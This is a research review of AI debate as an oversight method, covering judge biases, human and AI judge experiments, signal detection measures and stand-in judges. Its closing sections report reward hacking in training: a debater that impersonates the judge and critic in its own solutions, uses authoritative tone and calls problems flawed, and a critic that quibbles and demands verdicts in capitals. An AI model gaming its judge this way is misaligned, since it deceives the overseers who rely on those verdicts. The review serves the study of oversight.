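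They also tried two lengths with human judges, 80 to 110 words per argument and 300 to 350. In the pilot debates, which included both lengths, human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, nine found longer arguments easier to judge. This suggests that people can cope with fairly long debates when both sides write equally long arguments about a short question. It doesn't show what happens when one side writes more, which Liu and colleagues' verbosity condition comes closer to testing.

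An equal word limit prevents that imbalance, but it does not limit the number of claims. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the number of claims was more strongly linked to persuasion than the number of words. A debater could still fill 150 words with short assertions, and refuting an assertion usually takes more words than making one. Under the original debate proposal, refuting a single claim is enough to win, so an opponent does not need to answer them all, provided that the judge applies this rule. OpenAI's structured debates allowed only a few claims per round. Neither rule has been tested against debaters who make many short assertions.

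Limits on debate length can also be too tight. Judges in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues sometimes stopped too early. In 8% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had ended the debate immediately after changing sides, so the other debater had no chance to answer whatever had changed the judge's mind. Cutting the number of rounds may also remove that chance, which shortening each speech would preserve.

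## What the judge already believes

A judge may favour one answer before the debate starts, even if both debaters have the same word limits and speaking time. This is not always a fault, because evidence can still change a reasonable judge's mind. Suppose a judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the dishonest debater's answer is right, so the odds that the honest debater is right are 1 to 4. A reasonable judge multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the evidence in the debate is if the honest debater is right than if the honest debater is wrong. If it is six times as likely, the odds become 6 to 4 in the honest debater's favour and the judge changes sides.

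Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs and to undervalue the rest. A judge with this bias might treat the same evidence as only three times as likely under the right answer as under the wrong one. The odds then still favour the wrong answer, 4 to 3, and the honest debater loses a debate they should have won given the evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to overlook signs that it isn't. In a debate between two AI systems, trusting machines in general favours neither side, but it can sway a judge who knows or guesses which answer the AI would give if asked directly.

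### Sceptics and believers on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges then assessed specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks.

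Each judge said whether a claim was true or false, went through three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and then answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the AI roles and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. The judges could ask questions but could not see the sources themselves.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
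|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The sceptics started out only slightly less accurate than the others. A judge can believe that masks work without knowing how cloth masks compare with surgical ones, so people with very different general views can be wrong about specific claims almost equally often.

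Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate, but that difference was not statistically significant. The difference between the groups in debate's advantage over consultancy was not significant either. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because they did so badly in consultancy, which may be partly chance.

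A consultant arguing alone could easily change a judge's mind. Judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 73% of sessions, calculated from the published counts. Judges who started out right gave up the right answer 51% of the time when the consultant argued for a wrong one, while judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the consultant argued for it.

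Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from switching to wrong answers. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Confident mistakes were still hard to correct. After a debate, judges abandoned a wrong answer 62% of the time if their initial confidence was low, but only 33% of the time if it was high.

The design favours debate because the debate judges were selected and had already had practice. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, based on their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. The selection can't explain all of debate's advantage, because these judges' accuracy before the debates was only two points higher, but more careful judges may also benefit more from hearing an argument.

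### People with mistaken beliefs about science

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have weaker opinions, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that humans have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Each participant then read one debate on the specific question, or questioned one consultant about it, and answered again.

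| Condition and general belief | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, and consultancy produced no gain. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. It also had a larger share of people with false general beliefs, 49% against 40%. This difference matters little, because with the consultancy group's mix of beliefs, the debate group would have gone from about 45% to 60%, a gain of 15 points instead of 16.

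The number of judges who changed their answers gives a better test:

| Condition | Started wrong, switched to right | Started right, switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate corrected mistakes no more often than consultancy did. Its advantage came from far fewer people abandoning right answers, as in the COVID-19 experiment. If a group that started at 51.3% had switched at the same rates as the debate group, its accuracy would have risen 12 points, to about 63%. On this estimate, the low start accounts for four or five of the 16 points.

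Some of the gain could also be drift, since people who are unsure may guess again. In the debate group, 23 people changed their answers. If they had done so without regard to the truth, 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer, because more people had started out wrong. In fact 19 did, so drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Final accuracy was 57.6% for the debate judges and 48.8% for the consultancy judges, and chance could explain the difference in groups of this size. The evidence that debate improved its judges' answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ended up more accurate than the consultancy judges.

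Even after a debate, people with a false general belief were right only 44% of the time. If nearly all the judges of a question shared a misconception, a debater defending it could win more often than not, and training would reward defending the misconception.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is close to the result for the debated question but not significantly better than guessing, so it is unclear whether correcting one mistake helps people with related questions.

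### AI judges with and without assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. Most of these judges were far more accurate than people before the debates, probably because the facts were in their training data, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
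| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the honest debater's argument appeared first and 42% when it appeared second. Much of the small models' loss therefore comes from a bias toward the first argument.

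To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate reinforced GPT-5.2's initial leaning. Its accuracy rose from 86% to 99% with the true belief and fell from 17% to 6% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead improved with the false belief, from 4% to 20%.

These instructions are an imperfect substitute for a real conviction. They told the model to answer from an assigned perspective, but also to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than misunderstanding the debate.

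### Using confidence as a filter

If judges know when they are likely to be wrong, a developer could train only on their confident verdicts. Carro and colleagues tested this on verdicts that people gave after reading debates, including verdicts from participants who later discussed the case in groups. Accuracy was 61.3% across all the verdicts, 74.0% among those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, and 75.0% among those with a confidence of at least 85.

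The filter helps, but the stricter threshold keeps only 27.6% of the verdicts, and a quarter of those are still wrong. Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 gains just one point.

Growing more confident is a poor sign that a judge has learned something. In consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. In debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, although accuracy improved.

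Rahman and colleagues measured the same problem with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, a worse score than always saying 50%. Judges in both conditions were overconfident, most of all when more than 80% sure.

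Keeping only an AI judge's confident verdicts could do harm if the judge has been assigned a false belief, because most of the verdicts kept would be wrong. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one carried more confidence about 83% to 89% of the time for AI judges with the true belief, depending on the set-up. For those with the false belief, it did so only 10% to 37% of the time.

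The results with human judges come from debaters that were not trained against those judges. If only confident verdicts earned a reward, a dishonest debater would have a reason to make the judge confident as well as wrong. Nobody has shown that keeping only confident verdicts would still work under such training.

### Debaters who know what the judge believes

The debaters in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments did not know what their judges believed. In the 2025 experiments on moral and other contested questions, Carro and colleagues described a judge to each model and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote the description to conflict with the model's own view. For instance, a model that put duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge who sympathised with vigilantes.

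Models given a description of the judge often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely abandoned their own view without one. The experiment doesn't show that switching worked, because the judge, another AI model, had instructions to stay objective and did not act out the description.

A debater who knows the judge's biases poses a different danger from a judge who holds a mistaken belief. Suppose half of all judges trust personal stories too much and the other half trust statistics too much. A dishonest debater who doesn't know the judge has to pick one kind of argument, which will mislead at most half of them. One who knows the judge can pick the right kind each time and mislead them all. Errors that would have been spread across both sides then all favour the dishonest debater.

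If debaters choose their own answers, as in the original proposal, both might adopt the judge's mistaken view because it seems the easiest to defend, and the judge would never hear the case against it. Assigning opposing answers prevents this, though debaters can still tailor their arguments to the judge's beliefs.

The honest debater can also use knowledge of the judge's beliefs to address the judge's actual doubts. Rahman and colleagues tested this with AI judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew these details and 77.3% when they didn't. This is mildly reassuring, but the debaters had not been trained to exploit the information. Debaters may also learn a judge's beliefs even if the profile is hidden, because the judge's questions reveal the judge's doubts.

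In the 2025 experiments, the second debater also had an advantage from extra information, because they could read the first debater's argument before replying in the same round. The AI judge favoured the second debater more than chance would explain in five of the six pairings of models. Having both sides write at once removes this advantage, but telling both sides about the judge is not an equivalent fix, because that information may be more useful to the side the judge already favours.

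### Deferring to the machine

Outside experiments, a judge will often have seen the AI's answer before starting to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated which of two answers was right, saw GPT-4's answer, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. They knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

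Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research helped somewhat. But their final accuracy was 74%, about what they would have got by accepting every answer from the AI. The half of the participants who also received research questions, written by the AI to help them check its answer, were right 73% of the time. Experts judged that only 39% of these questions, on average, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer when the AI was wrong.

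Several participants explained that they had found nothing against the AI's answer, or, as one wrote, "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias. However, an unbiased person might also become somewhat more confident after an unsuccessful search. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the AI's answer is then 81% likely to be right. To separate bias from weak research, the experiment would have needed a group that researched the questions without seeing the AI's answer.

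Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people who could talk to a language model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. On general knowledge questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the model at all, and worse the longer they talked. This suggests that they answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, though harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so it isn't proof. The pattern did not appear in questions about long stories that participants had no time to read, where they would seldom have known the answer.

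The strategy can produce good scores without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and a model gets 70% right both on those 40 and on the other 60. The person answers the 40 correctly and accepts the model's answers to the rest, of which 42 are right. Together they score 82, while the model alone scores 70. The person corrected 12 of the model's 30 mistakes, all on questions they already knew the answers to.

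Now suppose a better model answers all 40 of those questions correctly and 54 of the other 60. The pair's score rises to 94, but the model alone also scores 94. The person corrects none of its six mistakes, and so no longer provides any oversight. To oversee a system that knows more than they do, judges must recognise mistakes on questions they could not have answered.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people already have little to add in this way. People were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Using both sides' confidence to decide whose answer to accept raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On the questions where the model was least confident, the researchers also showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's own answer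 was right. Where it was wrong, the rise was only 5.3 points and was not significant.

The kind of help people see may matter more than how long they spend looking at it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, people who saw the evidence an AI had gathered, but not its reasoning or verdict, did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. This resembles the advantage of verified quotations in debates about stories.

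Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-round debates, so their results don't show that debate would fail in the same way. An opponent could supply the contrary evidence that their participants failed to find, and a judge facing two AI systems can't defer to both. But a judge who knows which answer the AI normally gives may still lean towards it. The longer version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), proposes testing this by showing judges the AI's own answer before the debate or other procedure begins, and measuring whether extra time helps or harms those who start out wrong.

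## Statistical models and AI stand-ins for human judges

An experiment on belief or bias needs a few hundred human verdicts, but training a debater may need many thousands. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, people took about 11 minutes per session. At that rate, one person working full time would need about nine years to judge 100,000 debates. Human verdicts are expensive and, as Elasky and colleagues point out, often predate the training run, so they may not cover the arguments that debaters learn to make during it. Developers therefore need a substitute that can judge most debates.

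### Predicting the verdict

In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues use a reward predictor, a model that learns from debates people have already judged. It receives the same question, answers and debaters' statements as the judge and predicts the verdict, for example an 80% chance that the person would choose the first debater. Irving and colleagues assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the predictor should need less ability and less training data than the debaters. A developer can test how well the predictor matches a person by showing both the same debate.

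The predictor can fail by copying people's biases. If the judges favour long arguments, an accurate predictor will score them higher too, and more data will only make it reproduce this bias more closely. It can also make mistakes that people wouldn't. If honest debaters happened to quote more often in the debates it learned from, the predictor may reward quotations whether or not they support the claim, while a person would notice that a quotation was irrelevant. Even 95% agreement with people on those debates would not be very reassuring, because a dishonest debater that adds irrelevant quotations produces debates unlike them. Developers would need to keep comparing the predictor with people on new debates as training continues.

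Many experimenters ask an existing AI model to judge instead of collecting human verdicts. This is cheaper, but there is then no check that the model judges as people do.

Researchers also fit much smaller statistical models to their results. The logistic model that Liu and colleagues at Brown University used for their detective debates has two fitted numbers. Rahman and colleagues predicted whether a judge would be right from the judge's beliefs about COVID-19, experience with language models and political stance, plus a number for each participant's general accuracy. Such models are easy to inspect and can show which judges err more often. But they don't take the text of a debate as input, so they can't judge a debate or identify the argument that misled the human judge.

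### Sensitivity and leaning

Judge accuracy depends on both how well the judge can tell true claims from false ones and how readily the judge accepts claims in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these two factors. It assumes that each claim gives the judge some impression of its truth, and that the judge accepts the claim if this impression is strong enough. True claims make a stronger impression on average, but some false claims are more convincing than some true ones.

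Let H be the share of true claims the judge accepts and F the share of false claims the judge accepts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that true and false claims make, and is 0 for a judge who is guessing. The criterion, c, is the judge's threshold for accepting a claim. It is negative if the judge leans towards accepting claims and positive if the judge leans towards rejecting them.

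Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones:

1. z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.4) is −0.25.
2. d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.09.
3. c is −½ × (0.84 − 0.25), or about −0.29.

The judge has some ability to tell true from false, and leans towards accepting. A designer could try to correct the leaning or improve the sensitivity, with very different results:

| Judge | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy if half the claims are true |
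|---|---|---|---|
| Original, d′ = 1.09 and c = −0.29 | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Leaning removed, c = 0 | 71% | 29% | 71% |
| Sensitivity raised, d′ = 2 | 90% | 24% | 83% |

A judge with a low d′ needs better evidence, such as verified quotations or a critic who finds real flaws. Telling this judge to be more sceptical would make little difference to accuracy, because the judge would reject more true claims along with the false ones. A designer can change c more easily, by revising the instructions, paying the judge differently or requiring more confidence before the judge accepts a claim.

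The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so the most accurate judge is not always the best one for training. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives a formula for the best threshold. Suppose half the claims are true and accepting a false claim does three times as much harm as rejecting a true one. The judge in the example should then set the threshold, c, at about 1.0, accepting only 32% of true claims and 6% of false ones. If rejecting a true claim counts as 1 unit of harm, the total harm per 100 claims falls from 70 to 43, while accuracy falls from 70% to 63%.

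In a debate between two answers, the judge can't accept or reject both, but can still favour one position on the page or in the speaking order. In the detective debates, judges chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% of the time when that speaker was wrong. The same formulas give a d′ of only 0.10 and a c of −0.28. Part of this preference for the first speaker may reflect differences between the stories. Randomising the speaking order would even out the preference, but would not make judges better at telling who was right.

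### Applying the theory to debate judges

A researcher with a background in cognitive neuroscience has proposed using signal detection theory to study human judges in AI debate. The judge would rate the truth of each sub-claim and their confidence in that rating, then choose a winner, so each debate would provide many measurements instead of just a verdict. The researcher would calculate d′, which measures how well judges distinguish true sub-claims from false ones, and a similar measure of how well judges' confidence matches their accuracy. A third AI model, trained on data from psychology experiments, would flag sub-claims likely to exploit a bias.

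The proposal came without an experiment, and its author was unsure whether such a model could recognise manipulation in a long argument. But published results already allow a rough version of the calculation for whole verdicts. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, judges sided with the consultant in 183 of the 218 sessions where the consultant was right, and in 144 of the 230 where the consultant was wrong. This gives a d′ of 0.67 and a c of −0.66, which means the judges leaned heavily towards accepting what the consultant said. Without that bias, their accuracy would have risen only from 60% to about 63%. Debate judges reached 70%, so having an opponent seems to help judges in ways beyond making them more sceptical.

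The same distinction appears in an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on the visual puzzles used by Elasky and colleagues. The formulas give infinite values when a judge accepts all or none of the claims, so the figures below use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

| What the judge saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62 of 75 | 16 of 45 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
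| Consultancy | 74 of 75 | 22 of 45 | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| Debate | 75 of 75 | 10 of 45 | 3.2 | −0.9 |

The proposer's explanation made the judge more sensitive, meaning better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but also much more willing to accept answers in general. Adding a critic improved sensitivity further but left most of the bias toward accepting. The value of 3.2 is only approximate because the judge accepted every right answer, so the calculation needed a correction, and the result depends on the correction used.

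An explanation can also make a judge more inclined to accept answers, with little change in its ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI models to judge answers to questions about images. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer reduced the average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7%. Judges also rejected fewer right answers, so c (leaning) fell by 0.39 while d′ (discrimination) barely changed. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which hid most of the increase in accepted wrong answers. Arguments written with persuasion techniques had no more effect than ordinary explanations.

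More supporting text can make a judge stricter rather than more lenient. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of the checks that another AI had supposedly done. The judges still caught nearly every error, but the most susceptible one rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no account and 96% when it saw the most detailed one. Two of the five models hardly changed. A designer therefore has to measure the lean toward accepting or rejecting for each judge and each way of presenting the material, rather than apply a standard correction.

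Neither experiment had an opposing debater, and both used AI judges. The simple formulas also assume that a judge's impressions of true claims vary as much as its impressions of false ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses a version without this assumption. It relies on confidence ratings, which give more information than yes-or-no verdicts because each confidence level acts as a separate threshold.

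A bigger problem for debate is that d′ averages over questions. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones on most subjects, but does the reverse on the one claim in ten that involves conditional probabilities. The judge's overall d′ is a fairly good 1.83, but on conditional probabilities alone it is −2.56, far worse than guessing. Researchers would therefore need to calculate d′ separately for different kinds of claim.

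### Giving an AI judge a human profile

Instead of fitting a model to human verdicts, researchers can ask an AI model to play a particular person. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, gender, education, location, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each of their participants, then had it judge the same claims. They also tried GPT-4o without a profile. The figures show how often the AI judge and the person reached the same verdict:

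| AI judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Without a profile | 52.2% | 67.9% |
| With the participant's profile | 64.7% | 66.1% |

The profile helped in consultancy but not in debate. Agreement of about two thirds is also not far above the 58% expected from two judges who are each right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated.

To study judge hacking, researchers need a stand-in that makes the same mistakes as people. If the study's overall accuracy figures apply to the sessions in the table, the AI judge was wrong in about 47% of the debates that people got wrong when it had no profile, and in only about 30% when it had one. If its mistakes had been unrelated to people's, the shares would have been about 30% and 22%. The profiles made the AI judge more accurate than the people it was imitating, so it did not reproduce most of the errors that a dishonest debater could exploit.

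Carro and colleagues tried stronger ways of giving small models a true or false belief. They stated the belief in the model's instructions, added demographic details, and used a method called persona capping, which limits certain patterns of activity inside the model to steer it towards a belief. Combining all three worked best, and the models' answers matched the intended belief 79% of the time on average.

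The choice of method affected which judges appeared to do worse after debate. With persona capping, judges given true beliefs lost 16 to 19 percentage points of accuracy after debate, while the accuracy of those given false beliefs stayed about the same on average. Without persona capping, both groups became less accurate. An experimenter who used only one method could mistake its side effects for the way believers respond to debate.

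Larger models can also be misleading stand-ins. People with false general beliefs became much more accurate after debate and slightly less accurate after consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold those beliefs, showed the opposite pattern, with its accuracy falling from 13% to 8% after debate and rising from 11% to 21% after consultancy. Anyone who used this stand-in to choose a protocol for correcting false beliefs would have wrongly picked consultancy.

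### Models expect people to be rational

One reason for such mismatches may be that language models overestimate how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking several language models to predict what a participant would choose in 9,831 questions about gambles, such as whether to take a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each question.

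When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that strategy, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. GPT-4o gave similarly rational answers when asked to choose as a participant instead of predicting a choice, and adding demographic profiles did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions were closer to what people had done.

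People also overestimate how rational others are. In a second task, GPT-4o saw what someone had chosen and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Its judgements correlated with people's at 0.97. A simulated judge may therefore seem realistic to a researcher because both assume that people are more rational than they are. The only reliable check is to compare the simulated verdicts with those of real judges.

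These models date from 2024, and choosing a gamble differs from weighing an argument. But larger and newer models may not solve the problem. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested many models with experiments from economics and psychology designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. Judging a debate mostly involves deciding what to believe, so a more capable model could be worse at imitating a human judge.

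Training a model on human choices looks more promising than describing a person in a prompt. Liu and colleagues at Princeton note that earlier studies had captured people's choices between gambles with simple machine-learning models, and with a language model trained on the same data. The equivalent for debate would be a reward predictor trained on real judges' verdicts, including their mistakes.

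### What carries over to people

Three studies compared debate with consultancy using both human and AI judges. The table gives debate's advantage in final accuracy, in percentage points.

| Study | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 10 | 22 |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B as AI judge | 10 | 19 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 as AI judge | 9 | 2 |

Debate did better in every comparison, although neither difference in the last row was statistically significant. This gives some reason to trust an AI judge on which protocol is better overall, at least when the judge has no assigned beliefs. An AI judge's results do not show how large the advantage would be for people, or whether debate would help them at all. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after reading a debate, while Claude became less accurate.

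Findings from AI judges about what information reaches the judge are probably safer to apply to human judges than findings about how the judge weighs it. If a protocol lets a debater hide a decisive passage, neither a human nor an AI judge can take it into account. But if an AI judge resists jargon or abandons a false belief, a designer learns little about whether people would do the same.

Stand-ins also help researchers prepare experiments on people. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o filter their COVID-19 claims for plausibility and other qualities, then made the final selection by hand. Liu and colleagues at Brown used six AI judges to choose manipulated speeches, and the chosen speeches did sway people. But the researchers did not show people the speeches the AI judges had rejected, so it is unclear whether the screening found the most dangerous manipulations or missed some that work only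 on humans. Including a random sample of the rejected speeches in the human study would test this.

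## What debaters learn when winning is rewarded

Training can produce manipulations that nobody designed, unlike those in the detective debates, which researchers designed. The same judge scores a model's arguments repeatedly, and each time reinforcement learning makes the arguments that scored above average more likely, including any that misled the judge.

Reward hacking means earning more reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure. In debate it takes the form of judge hacking, which researchers can detect when the judge's approval rises while the share of correct answers stalls or falls. In one experiment, an AI judge scored a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94% during training, while the share of correct solutions stayed at 20%. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising approval.

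### Training with and without a critic

In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent prevents this. They used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the training.

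One copy of the model, Alice, solves the problem with an answer of her own choosing, and another copy, Bob, criticises her solution. The researchers compared three formats:

- A: the judge reads only Alice's solution.
- AB: the judge also reads Bob's critique.
- ABA: the judge also reads Alice's rebuttal of the critique.

In all three, the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In a separate run, the researchers rewarded Alice for matching the known answer, to estimate how much the model could learn from a perfect judge.

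### Measuring the judge's reliability

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. Suppose Alice solves 60 of 100 problems both early and late in training:

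| Stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 54 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 66% | 0.62 |
| Late | 58 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 90% | 0.27 |

Approval has risen by 24 percentage points although Alice has not improved, and the MCC has more than halved. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers, so it can detect hacking by either side.

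Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking. But MCC could also fall without reward hacking, because as Alice improves, her obvious mistakes disappear and the remaining ones are harder to spot. That would not explain a fall in her accuracy, so the two measures are best read together.

### What the critic changed

When the judge read only Alice's solution, its approval kept rising while its MCC steadily fell. Alice's accuracy rose, peaked and then declined. With Bob's critiques, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of declining. The peaks on problems outside the training set were close together:

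| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique (AB) | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the known answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The estimate is also based on four training runs with a critic and three without.

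The absence of a decline matters more in practice, because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked on tasks without known answers. A developer who trained Alice alone would see approval still rising, keep training, and end up with a worse model.

Debate also took longer to reach its peak. Half of each batch trained Bob instead of Alice's solutions, and each update was a quarter of the usual size to keep training stable. To measure progress, the researchers matched Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, and there was no clear sign that they were just repeatedly countering each other's latest tricks.

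### The exploits that appeared

Without a critic, Alice learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such commentary, and by 60% almost all did. She also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge never changed, so the text it was reading must have caused the shift in its evaluations.

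In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the top of a secretary's pile, in that order, over the course of a day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. If letter 8 is finished by lunch, in how many different orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes next, so the order depends only on which of the first seven letters remain, and she answered 2^7, or 128.

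But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may receive it after typing some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities instead of one, and the correct total is 704. Alice's solution included approving remarks written as if by Bob and the judge, although this format had no Bob. The judge repeated her reasoning and accepted her answer.

Such tricks are easy to learn because they work on almost any problem, while a mathematical idea may help with only a few. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on known answers did much worse on new problems. The model trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of its reward on them. It had partly learned how to get favourable verdicts from the judge, which did not depend on having seen similar mathematics.

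Alice no longer developed the same tricks when Bob was in the debate, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. In one debate, she minimised an expression by choosing a value that no positive numbers could produce. Bob pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge ruled against her. A confident tone is less useful to Alice when the next speaker can name the error, which may explain the improvement. However, the researchers say they do not fully understand why debate kept the judge reliable.

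### What the critic learned

Bob's tactics were less reassuring. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, for instance by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The judge rarely sided with him on such quibbles. In an account for a general audience, Kenton and colleagues describe him writing in capitals and demanding a verdict against an "irrefutable" flaw.

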